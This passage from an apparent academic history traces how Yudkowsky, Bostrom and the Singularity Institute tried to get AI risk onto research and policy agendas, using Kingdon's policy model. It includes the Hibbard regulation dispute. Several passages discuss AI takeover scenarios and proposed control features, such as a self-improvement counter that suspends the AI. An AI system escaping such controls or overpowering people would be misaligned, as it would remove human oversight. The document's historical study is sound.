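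Both men were persistent. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, when he was seventeen, and by 2000 he had spent three years making websites about the subject without pay. Bostrom published a paper on the arrival of superintelligence in 1998 and was still writing about it fifteen years later. Of the resources in Kingdon's definition, Yudkowsky invested mostly time and energy, since he had little money or reputation to lose. Bostrom risked more of his reputation, because many philosophers in 2002 would have associated the subject with science fiction.

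Yudkowsky's social acuity was uneven. He thought hard about how different readers would react, but he also published his low opinion of academic AI where any academic could read it. In *LIST* (1999), the rules for a mailing list he set up that year, he invited people with "time, brains, influence, or money" and promised to relax the entry standards for any millionaire who was vaguely interested. He also banned discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, the questions with which Bostrom made his name. Bostrom also defined the problem more effectively than Yudkowsky. The term "existential risk" put AI in the same class as nuclear war and engineered disease, which people already feared, while "Friendly AI" meant little to anyone who had not read Yudkowsky.

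The institute was slow to build a team. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it still needed an executive director and bright programmers. It hired a director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Bostrom worked largely alone until 2005, when he became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Leading by example is the hardest item to apply to science. In policy it means showing that a proposal works, so for Friendly AI it would have meant solving part of the problem in a way that other researchers could check. Yudkowsky had no such result by 2005, and the institute had cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003. Bostrom had no technical result either, but he had shown that somebody could write about existential risk and still get a good academic job, which may have reassured younger philosophers.

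Both men therefore look somewhat like entrepreneurs, Bostrom more than Yudkowsky. But scholars compiled these lists largely by studying people who succeeded, so the lists are little help in judging how many equally connected and persistent people failed. Bostrom scores high on them, yet he had not got computer scientists to work on AI risk by 2005.

### Donors

Donors responded sooner than anyone else. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute from that year. He and Sabine Atkins founded the institute with Yudkowsky less than seven months after the Plan appeared. An archived encyclopedia article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, credits the couple with the institute's first funding but gives no amount. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names the largest contributors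 since 2000, each of whom gave at least $500,000. The couple are not listed, so they probably gave less than that in total.

The institute appears to have had little money. *SIAI*, an online analysis of its accounts, lists short-form tax returns for 2002, 2003 and 2004. The Internal Revenue Service then allowed a charity to use the short form only if it took in less than $100,000 that year. The institute therefore took in less each year than the $100,000 that Yudkowsky had thought prudent for two developers. In each of those years it reported a grant to Yudkowsky for his work on AI. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000, and when Emerson arrived that March he was only the second full-time employee.

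Larger patrons came next. Between December 2005 and February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans did the same up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. All three, counting Thiel's foundation, eventually gave at least $500,000. The individual campaigns were still small. Thiel's entire match was less than the institute spent on a single conference in 2007, about $101,600, and less than the $118,803 that it discovered in 2009 a former contractor had stolen.

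In its *Strategic Plan* of August 2011, the Singularity Institute said that raising another $500,000 would let it hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer programme and offer prizes. Eleven years after its founding, it was still much closer to Yudkowsky's two-developer stage than to his $10 million stage.

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that the famous people he wanted did not take calls from strangers and would get in touch only after reading something that interested them. Donors did more or less arrive this way, though not through the articles he had in mind. From 2010 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about scientific thinking. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through that story. The institute also found money and staff through LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started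 in 2009.

Donors could refuse to fund the institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned its staff in February 2011 and published a long critique in May 2012 that advised against giving to it. Among other reasons, he cited its lack of impressive endorsements, so by then the institute's lack of a claim to a hearing was losing it money as well as readers.

### Whether a donor resembles an official

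Unlike most officials, a donor can decide alone. Thiel did not need a committee, a majority or a public reason. A gift could create a research post within weeks, and its holder could work full time on a problem that no university would have hired anyone to study. For an advocate who wants only a research post, a donor is a better person to persuade than an official.

The officials who took up Paul Ellwood's HMO plan could commit a government to it, whereas Thiel committed only himself by donating. A computer science professor could have gone through all of 2006 without knowing about Thiel's donation. The closest equivalent to a donor in Ellwood's story is whoever funded his research organization, not the officials Ellwood persuaded.

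Yudkowsky's wishes for his board support the same conclusion. Ellwood needed officials to use their authority on behalf of his idea, but Yudkowsky treated donors' authority as a hazard and wanted rich supporters to give money and then leave the important decisions to the engineers.

The Atkinses fit even less well as officials. Kingdon's entrepreneurs invest money, among other things, so the Atkinses were entrepreneurs themselves when they paid to set up an institute for a cause they believed in. Thiel and Tallinn were perhaps between officials and entrepreneurs, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues had to persuade them first, and the two then persuaded other donors to give by offering to match their gifts.

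A donor can have a wider effect by paying for posts at institutions that a field already respects. Bostrom's institute at Oxford began with money from James Martin, a technology writer who had given the university a large sum to study the problems of the coming century. Martin's gift did not oblige any philosopher to care about existential risk. But the institute carried the university's name, and a student could join it without leaving academic life, whereas a job at the Singularity Institute meant giving up the usual career. No donor paid for AI safety work at many universities at once until 2015.

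### Philosophers

Philosophers had little money to offer, but they could give journal space, academic posts and citations. They could also raise objections, a sign that they took an argument seriously. Bostrom got some of each, partly because he connected existential risk to questions his colleagues already discussed.

The clearest example is "Astronomical Waste", which Bostrom published in 2003 in *Utilitas*, a journal devoted largely to utilitarian ethics. He argued that utilitarians, who want to bring about as much well-being as possible, should care far more about developing technology safely than about developing it quickly. They have a reason to want rapid development, since a civilization spread across the galaxies could support enormous numbers of happy lives. If such a civilization could last a billion years, though, a delay of ten million years would take away only 1 percent of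 that time. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay, and nobody expects caution to take nearly that long.

A reader can accept the arithmetic and reject the conclusion, for instance by denying that people have a duty to create extra happy lives. Philosophers were familiar with this kind of disagreement, so Bostrom had given them a problem they knew how to work on. Computer scientists got mostly a warning and an unfamiliar vocabulary from Yudkowsky's writing about Friendly AI.

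But the argument was about existential risk in general. Bostrom's most prominent papers of those years were about reasoning from one's own existence and about whether people live in a computer simulation. His 2003 paper specifically on the ethics of superintelligence came out in an obscure conference volume. He seems to have earned his standing on other subjects and invested some of it in his work on AI.

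The advocates' efforts were slow to produce results. In 2010 David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind, published a long analysis of the Singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later printed many replies. The institute had invited Chalmers to speak at its conference the year before, and it later claimed him as one of several speakers who went on to do relevant work. By then a philosopher could write about superintelligence without much embarrassment. But a philosophy journal doesn't determine what computer scientists study, and most of them probably never saw the issue.

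### Researchers

AI risk could get onto the agenda of AI research only if researchers spent some of their own working time on it. The institute first tried to persuade people on the edge of the field. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design for a self-improving AI in time for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto that promoted nanotechnology. Supporters held a session on the Singularity at Foresight's spring meeting in 2001, and Yudkowsky spoke there again in 2003. The meetings were useful for finding sympathizers, but few people there could have admitted a doctoral student or accepted a conference paper.

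Yudkowsky had worked out his own version of Kingdon's softening up before the institute existed. He graded people by "shock level", meaning the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, and advised writers not to take readers up more than two levels at once. A magazine article might mention intelligent machines, leave out minds that could rebuild the solar system, and include a web address where curious readers would find the stronger material. In *Memetics* (2000), a list of ten rules in mock-biblical English, he recommended enough future shock for the audience to feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". He also required that people who went on to read everything should not feel that the first article had deceived them. He estimated that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful helper.

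This was shrewd advice for dealing with alarm, but alarm was probably not the main obstacle among AI researchers, who wanted to know whether there was anything to work on. Softening up can make an audience stop objecting. In Washington that may be most of what an advocate needs, because somebody else will introduce the bill and set a date for the vote. An official who has heard about HMOs for five years can approve a plan for them in an afternoon. In a research field, softening up leaves most of the work undone, because a professor who has come to think Friendly AI a reasonable concern after five years of hearing about it still needs a question that she can make progress on and publish.

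Repetition also helps less when the same people keep hearing the message. In 2004 the institute sent subscribers a bulletin, Emerson's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), every other month. The institute's donors at the time were mostly transhumanists and futurists, and the subscribers were probably much the same people. Kingdon's specialists repeated themselves to colleagues who disagreed with them but had to keep meeting them because they all worked on health or transport policy, whereas computer scientists could ignore a mailing list.

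The institute reached a less friendly audience in 2006, when it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford. The Summit became an annual conference and had about a thousand attendees by 2011. Its speakers included Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who was sceptical of much that he heard there, and Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google. Yudkowsky was an outsider who could not easily get invitations to respected conferences. These speakers gave the subject some of the standing he lacked, though they did not necessarily agree with the organizers.

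Sympathetic editors also helped. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wanted to build general intelligence, included a long paper by Yudkowsky in a collection he edited with Cassio Pennachin. (Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007.) Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) and gave Yudkowsky two chapters, one of them on AI. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in December 2009. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky's chapter on AI.

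Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, got into the field's main textbook nine years after founding his institute, through a chapter commissioned by the philosopher Bostrom. One of the textbook's two authors had already spoken at Yudkowsky's conference. None of these people held authority over computer science, and each controlled just one book or event. Persuading them one after another worked, but it was slow, and it depended on Bostrom having the standing to be heard, which Yudkowsky lacked.

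The mention probably reached more future researchers than everything the institute had published, but it led few of them to work on the problem. In August 2011 the institute was still planning to visit universities and mathematics competitions to look for recruits, and it hoped to host tenured professors during their sabbaticals if it could raise the money. It held its first research workshop, a week on logic, probability and self-reference, in November 2012.

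## Why the advocates proposed no law

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no bill ready for a policy window in the early 2000s, partly because they had little money and few contacts in government. Yudkowsky, at least, also chose not to propose one. By 2001 he had published his reasons for thinking regulation would make matters worse.

### The solution came first

*The Plan to Singularity* offered superhuman AI as a remedy for the dangers of nanotechnology, not for any danger from AI itself. Yudkowsky (2000) gave more reasons for building it in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of beliefs with the same date as the Plan. He hoped it would end poverty, pain and old age, and pointed out that 150,000 people die every day. He thought humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He also suggested that creating superintelligence might still be a goal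 everyone could share if it were certain to exterminate humanity.

The danger from AI itself comes up mainly as a complication. Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would also be "super-ethical", and he wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things less simple. He revised the page in April 2001, so the remarks on Friendly AI, or any other passage, may have been added after January 2000. But even the revised version puts the creation of superhuman intelligence first. By 2010 the institute had reversed the emphasis. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's aim as preventing a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improving machines quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

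Yudkowsky therefore fits Kingdon's pattern of a solution in search of problems fairly well, but his solution changed along the way. He went from wanting a superhuman AI soon to wanting only a particular kind, which he did not yet know how to build. Bostrom fits the pattern less well, since he had written about when superintelligence might arrive but was not trying to build it. (None of this affects whether the danger is real. People can come across a real problem while looking for a use for something else.)

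The order helps explain why the advocates proposed no law. In 2000 the institute hoped to build a superhuman AI itself, so a law restricting such projects would have restricted the institute. Yudkowsky also opposed lobbying against nanotechnology, though he feared it greatly. He argued in the *Principles* that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists, and that if Congress were persuaded to regulate nanotechnology, it would soon regulate AI too. Kingdon had noticed that success on one subject makes it easier to pass something similar on a related one, an effect he called spillover. His entrepreneurs hurry to take advantage of spillover, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to avoid causing it.

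His readers would mostly have agreed. He traced their outlook to libertarian science fiction and "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", the belief that free markets could replace the state. Many transhumanists would have rejected an AI bill on principle.

### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) made a more careful case in June of that year, in a chapter on policy in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The chapter begins with a warning about how people react to risks of extinction. Someone who finds all such risks equally unacceptable may choose a plan with a 5 percent chance of avoiding the risk altogether and a 95 percent chance of leaving humanity with a 90 percent risk. The alternative might be a plan with a fixed 20 percent risk. The first plan carries a 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent chance of extinction, more than four times that of the alternative.

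He was thinking of efforts to stop AI, but he made up the numbers, and the result depends on them. If a failed ban leaves a 90 percent risk, attempting a ban is better than accepting a 20 percent risk only if the ban has more than about a 78 percent chance of success. If a failed ban leaves a 40 percent risk, the break-even chance is 50 percent. He spends much of the chapter trying to show that a failed attempt to stop AI would make things considerably worse.

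Yudkowsky compared Friendly AI with four other things, starting with nanotechnology. He thought a benevolent AI could help with nanotechnology by working on defences and refusing to design weapons, but he saw no way for nanotechnology to make AI safer. He concluded that people should deal with AI first.

He also argued that faster computers make an AI easier to build, until a good hacker can do it or people do it by accident. They do not obviously make it easier to build a benevolent one, which he thought depended on understanding. Delay would bring faster computers, and so would help careless builders more than careful ones.

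He also predicted that making an AI benevolent would take at most a tenth of the programming work needed for the rest of it, so a Friendly AI project would lose little time to rivals that ignored safety. This would no longer hold if computers became powerful enough for projects to evolve an AI by trial and error. In that case he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. The estimate of a tenth had little support, since nobody had finished a theory of how to do the work.

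The last comparison was with public opinion. Public approval could bring donations, and academic approval could lead more projects to take precautions. But a frightened public would demand policies that didn't work, and Yudkowsky expected misinformation to peak "at the worst possible time".

He then marked three policies with a plus or a minus. He gave regulation a minus, mainly because he expected Congress or a committee to enforce whatever its members found most plausible. All the proposals he had heard involved an unbreakable command, like the Three Laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought such commands were useless for a machine that could redesign itself, because once it stopped wanting to be benevolent, the programmers would already have failed. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might disrupt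 all the others. He also expected official approval of any theory, including his own, to slow the search for a better one.

He also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule. Guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check this fairly easily, but could hardly check whether programmers had deceived themselves about their motives when they taught an AI its goals. He compared a Friendly AI law to one requiring modular code, which is divided into separate, manageable parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

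Yudkowsky also gave a minus to relinquishment, or giving the technology up altogether, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for in *Wired* in 2000. He objected that Joy's "we" did not exist, because even if the United States and most other countries stopped, computers would keep improving until an uncooperative country, a small group or a single programmer could build an AI. He invited anyone who thought a worldwide ban possible to try banning nuclear weapons first, since they have few civilian uses. He also argued that even an unsuccessful campaign would do harm, because it would make AI seem evil and so make it harder to spread the theory of Friendly AI among researchers.

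Only selective support got a plus. It meant speeding up the technology one wanted. Each donation or sympathetic researcher would help a little immediately, whereas regulation would do no good without a certain level of political power. Yudkowsky recommended that the institute work on its own Friendly AI, develop the theory and persuade other projects to adopt it. Anyone else who wanted to help could do the same or support the institute. This advice suited an organization short of money, but it does follow from his premises.

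The institute's proposals did not need a government to adopt them. One was selective support, which was an alternative in Kingdon's terms because it specified what to do, who should do it and who might pay. The institute also wrote guidelines on Friendly AI for developers to use voluntarily.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists, including SL4. The critique called the institute's neglect of politics a "fundamental error" (Hibbard 2003).

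Hibbard argued that companies and governments, not researchers, would decide what the most powerful AIs were for. They would own the machines, buying or even seizing researchers' discoveries, and would build them to pursue profit or power. He expected the dangerous machines to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by an agency that monitored AI projects and enforced rules, could make the owners protect everyone else. His other criticisms were technical, but one also had a political side, because the institute's guidelines left terms such as "good" and "valid" undefined and a company could define them to suit itself.

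Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that the danger came from accidents, not conflicts of interest. He argued that someone who tried to build a superhuman AI to make a company richer would not understand the problem well enough to control the AI, and would probably destroy the company along with everyone else. He listed and rejected six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that many AIs would improve gradually at about the same rate, and that a government employee could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

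He also admitted that he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood the subject well enough to have written them. He added that he might treat Hibbard's concerns as ordinary politics if AIs were not going to improve themselves suddenly. Two weeks later, Ben Goertzel identified this as the main disagreement. Government regulation and careful review might help if AI developed gradually, but perhaps not if one program suddenly raced ahead of everything else.

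On 26 May, Hibbard (2003) replied under the same subject line. He saw three choices: prohibit AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and he put the chance that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1. But he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, and thought even the first machines might be decades away. He expected no serious political demand for regulation until they arrived, and he thought regulating the experiments of 2003 would be "counter-productive". Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, he expected the public to be frightened and politicians to have to respond. He was close to describing one of Kingdon's policy windows.

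The same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May that his case rested on the danger of unregulated AI, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate it. He had no experience of politics or law enforcement and expected professionals to improve on his ideas. At this point he had a problem and an audience in mind but no worked-out policy proposal, and he then tried to write one.

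His draft covered any machine that could learn and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, with *N* perhaps 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as the only thing it was rewarded for. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language. Projects that needed the computing power for something harmless could apply for an exemption.

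Hibbard suggested two ways to enforce this. The stricter one would let only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project build these machines. The looser one would license private projects if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and proved to them that their designs complied. In both cases, officials would look for illegal projects by watching for large computers and expert designers. Powerful chips might switch themselves off if too many were connected without a certificate. Treaties would set up international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not secretly turn nuclear material into weapons.

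### How good the two cases were

The draft answered more of Yudkowsky's challenge than he had probably expected. Officials can measure computing power, license projects and track chip factories. Hibbard suggested that intelligent machines might first appear at a facility such as one running at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. His threshold was 10¹⁵, 25 times higher, so the rule would have affected nobody in 2003, which is consistent with his view that it was too early to interfere. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. In the early 2020s, single AI chips passed 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision that AI programs use.

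The rule about happiness was the weakest part. Yudkowsky argued in a chapter a few years later that an AI trained to value smiling faces might fill space with microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard disputed the comparison behind this argument, but by 2004 he had already changed his design, adding a layer in which people's expressions of agreement would correct what the machine counted as happiness. If Congress had passed his draft in 2003, the law would have required something close to a design that Hibbard replaced a year later. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about giving one theory official approval.

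It is much weaker evidence against licences, inspections or controls on chips, which do not depend on knowing the correct theory. Yudkowsky also lowered his standard for a law. In 2001 he objected that no law could be verifiable in court and also guarantee a Friendly AI, but in 2003 he asked only for a rule that would improve the chances. Few safety laws could meet the 2001 standard. For example, people find rules about brakes and seat belts worth having even though they do not guarantee that nobody dies in a car.

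His own plan depended on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. But they could do so only if they knew about it. In a chapter he wrote in 2007 for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he complained that Friendly AI was "absent from the conceptual landscape" of AI research. So by his own account, after six years of persuasion, researchers still lacked the awareness that was supposed to make regulation unnecessary.

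Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. The most powerful AI systems now run on computers that cost billions of dollars and belong to a few rich companies. But he offered no calculation to support his near-certainty that unregulated AI would be unsafe. His remarks on timing also make "fundamental error" sound too strong for 2003, because if nobody would demand regulation for decades, the institute was not missing an opportunity to pass a law.

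Kingdon's specialists prepare proposals in advance, and the advocates may have missed an opportunity to do the same. Congress was not completely out of reach, since Hibbard mentioned that people on the SL4 mailing list had been discussing testimony before a committee of Congressman Brad Sherman. Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected public alarm about AI, and Yudkowsky expected it to produce bad laws. That gave him a reason to draft a better law in advance, but he did not, probably because he thought no good law was possible until somebody understood how to build a Friendly AI.

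### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky (2001) also thought politics needed too many people and took too long. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, written that October, he answered someone who had suggested political strategies for transhumanists, apparently including a breakaway community. He accepted that movements requiring most of a country's population sometimes succeed, and named the American Revolution and Martin Luther King. But he thought they cost billions of dollars and took a generation, even with a core of activists who gave their whole lives to the cause. A research project, he argued, might need serious money and talented people, but not a majority. He suggested imagining that nothing one did with one's life would do any good unless it was finished by 2008.

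The argument is reasonable if the 2008 deadline is, since a campaign that takes a generation, or about twenty-five years, could not finish in seven. But nobody had built a superhuman AI by 2008, and a campaign begun in 2001 would have had its twenty-five years by 2026. Yudkowsky admitted that political plans looked "a lot less silly" to someone thinking fifty years ahead. He therefore rejected them because of his forecast as well as his opinion of politics.

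He turned these remarks into a general theory in his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single group refuses to cooperate, and he put the worldwide relinquishment of a technology in this class. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task. He pointed out that raising $100 million for a project is hard but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

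Yudkowsky warned that majoritarian strategies take decades and depend partly on luck, the public's willingness to listen, and events that campaigners do not control. He added that history books mostly describe the movements that had some effect and leave out the far larger number that had none. Kingdon would have agreed with nearly all of this. But Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs prepare a proposal and wait for a policy window. Yudkowsky in effect argued against becoming one when he advised choosing a task that could succeed without a window.

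How far the argument applies to AI depends on how much damage one machine can do. A law can help if most AIs are benevolent and can protect people from the rest, because then it is enough for most builders to behave well. But if the first AI to reach some level of intelligence can quickly overpower everything else, that AI has to be Friendly, however well most builders behave. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, so he concentrated on getting a single project right. He described this as an extremely difficult local strategy.

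Both politics and the sort of project that his theory recommended were out of the institute's reach. Its income from 2002 to 2004 was under $100,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the $100 million in his example.

The chapter was less hostile to law than the one from 2001. Yudkowsky thought that if AIs improved gradually and somebody knew how to build a Friendly one, legislation might require researchers to report publicly how they meant to keep their AIs benevolent, or penalize those whose AIs caused damage. Under those conditions, both are reasonable answers to the challenge he had given Hibbard five years earlier. He also wrote that if no sudden jumps happened, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. This was too optimistic because, by his own estimate, such a strategy takes decades to build up. Anyone who waited to see how AI developed might have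 to start a political movement when it was already needed.

Two years later the institute objected to a restrictive global treaty on narrower grounds. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it would bring. Their "primary approach" was still to promote Friendly AI, but they now also wanted more research on methods of international cooperation and on ways to avoid an arms race that the country least concerned about safety might win.

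### Whether Friendly AI was a feasible proposal

Yudkowsky's preferred alternative was research, so it had to survive among researchers. Kingdon's criteria for survival are feasibility, fit with values, cost and other constraints. Here the other constraints would come from funders, referees and hiring committees instead of voters and politicians.

Friendly AI did well on cost, since one person with a computer could work on the theory. The work didn't need the public's consent either. It also did reasonably well on values, because hardly anyone objects to benevolent machines. But AI had a history of exaggerated promises, and many researchers preferred working programs to speculation about minds far beyond the human level, so a referee could approve of the goal and still consider the subject premature.

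Yudkowsky's proposal did worst on technical feasibility. Paul Ellwood could show officials the Kaiser plans, which were already treating patients. Yudkowsky had a long document that he described in 2003 as "confessedly incomplete". But feasibility means something different in research. A government wants some assurance that a policy will work before paying for it, while a scientist can reasonably begin a project without knowing how it will turn out, as long as they know what to do first.

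In a study of basic cancer research, the sociologist Joan Fujimura called a problem "doable" when scientists could align their tasks at three levels: the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world. Scientists must be able to do the experiment with the methods available, the laboratory must have the staff, money and equipment for it, and people outside, such as funders and other researchers, must want the result. Much of the scientists' work is planning and coordinating to make these fit together.

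Friendly AI offered very little for the experiment to start with. One of Yudkowsky's safety features in *Creating Friendly AI* was a counter that tracked how many improvements an AI had made to itself while its programmers were not watching. After 50,000 improvements, the AI's goals would rate further growth as slightly undesirable instead of highly desirable, and the AI would call the programmers. If it somehow went past 51,000, growth would become highly undesirable and the AI would suspend itself until they arrived. A programmer could have written the counter in an afternoon, but nobody in 2001 had an AI that could make 50,000 useful improvements to itself, so nobody could test whether the feature would work.

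The available methods did not help much either. Yudkowsky wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that people using neural networks, programs that learn from examples, could not tell how they reached their decisions. Evolutionary programming, which develops programs through random variation and selection, did not reliably preserve the goal the programmer had set. He thought Friendly AI required a goal that stayed exactly the same as the AI repeatedly improved itself. A researcher who took this seriously would have had to give up the field's most powerful tools with nothing to replace them.

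The laboratory was a problem for anyone with a supervisor or a grant. A doctoral student has a few years to produce results that examiners can judge, and Yudkowsky's theory still lacked definitions of its main terms. Hardly anyone in the social world was waiting for the answer. His literature search, reported in the same chapter, found mostly brief, non-technical papers that did not refer to one another. Friendly AI was therefore not doable for an ordinary working researcher in 2001, although someone with private support and no need for a career could think about it full time.

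Yudkowsky offered AI researchers a question without a way of working on it, and told them that their own methods were unsuitable. In cancer research, by contrast, Fujimura (1988) described how a theory that certain genes cause cancer spread as a package with the recombinant DNA techniques that scientists could use to test it. A laboratory that adopted the package got both a question and a way of working on it.

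Researchers could make progress on some neighbouring problems. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, which a benevolent machine would presumably need to do, though they did not present this as a response to AI risk. A special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics followed in 2006. Its articles mostly dealt with the ethics of specialized systems in the near future, and one expressly dismissed the doomsday scenarios of films. Yudkowsky acknowledged that machine ethics was now "on the map", though perhaps without superintelligence.

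By 2010 the institute was describing smaller problems. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that theoretical computer scientists study programs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals. They could begin with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. A mathematician could start on this with pencil and paper, without waiting for anyone to build a superhuman AI.

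## Problem recognition and windows in AI research, 2000 to 2016

In 2010 the Singularity Institute could offer mathematicians a few small problems to start on, but hardly any AI researchers worked on them. Five years later many of the field's best-known researchers signed a letter calling for work on AI safety, and one donor gave $10 million to fund it. Under Kingdon's model, a change like this becomes likely when somebody attaches a proposal to a recognized problem while a window is open. Whether that happened here depends on what researchers had come to see as a problem, what opened the window, and who used it.

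### How a condition becomes a problem

Knaggård (2015), in *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker*, takes from Kingdon three ways people come to see a condition as a problem. They compare the condition with their idea of how things should be, compare their country's performance with that of other countries, or put the subject in a different category.

In 2000 most AI researchers compared their programs with human abilities and found them far too weak, while Yudkowsky worried that AI would become too powerful. No other country had a safer kind of AI research for them to compare with their own. Bostrom tried to change how AI was categorized by classing it with nuclear war, but few computer scientists read him.

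Indicators, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events prompt people to make such comparisons. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* uses the rise in deaths from opioid addiction, which American doctors began to report in the early 2000s, as an example of an indicator. Petridou and colleagues quote the political scientist Thomas Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, which has to be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm has to be concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers have to learn of the event at almost the same time.

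### Counterparts in AI research

A research field has rough equivalents of these and of the forces in Kingdon's politics stream. The descriptions of each period below are judgements, not measurements.

| In Kingdon's model | In AI research | Around 2000 | By early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Benchmark results, surveys | Chess, computer speed | Rapid gains in image recognition |
| Focusing events | Serious accidents | None | None that researchers tied to superhuman AI |
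| Feedback | Failures of current methods | Programs too limited to be useful | Image recognition that tiny changes could fool |
| Public mood | Funding climate, confidence | Cautious | Very optimistic |
| Organized interests | Companies, professional societies | Little interest in the danger | Large companies competing for researchers |
| Turnover of officials | New society presidents, new students | Regular, with no visible effect | Some sympathetic leaders |

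The best-known indicator around 2000 was computer speed. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published charts of how much computing a thousand dollars could buy, and extended the curve to the point where a cheap machine would match a human brain. Readers who already thought intelligent machines were dangerous would have found this alarming, but most others saw it as good news about computers.

Feedback did not help the advocates either. Companies had spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, but many were costly to maintain and useless outside a narrow task. Funding fell, and some researchers stopped calling their work AI. Researchers who were still embarrassed about having promised too much were not receptive to warnings that AI might become dangerously capable.

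The indicators changed in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, a test of how well programs recognize objects in photographs, the winning neural network left the right answer out of its five best guesses for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4 percent. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in December 2013, and a month later Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general intelligence.

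These figures measured ability, and the nearest thing to an indicator of danger came from people who were already worried. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked 549 people in and around AI when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 who replied typically gave even odds of this by some time between 2040 and 2050, and they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. The survey is weak evidence of what ordinary researchers thought, because the response rate was low and some of the groups had attended conferences on general AI. It does fit the remark in the Maricopa Community Colleges textbook page that policy entrepreneurs and interest groups use figures to advance ideas they already favour.

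### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

People usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents. After an airliner crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and regulators order a change to every aircraft of that type. Bostrom argued in "Existential Risks" that this method cannot work for a disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, because nobody could apply the lesson. People would have to anticipate such a disaster and pay to prevent it before they had seen one. He also doubted that they could rely on institutions and attitudes formed by experience with smaller risks.

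If he was right, the advocates lacked the most dramatic opportunity in Kingdon's model, a disaster that draws attention to the problem. A campaigner for airline safety can draft a proposal and keep it ready for the next crash, but a campaigner against human extinction has no such event to wait for.

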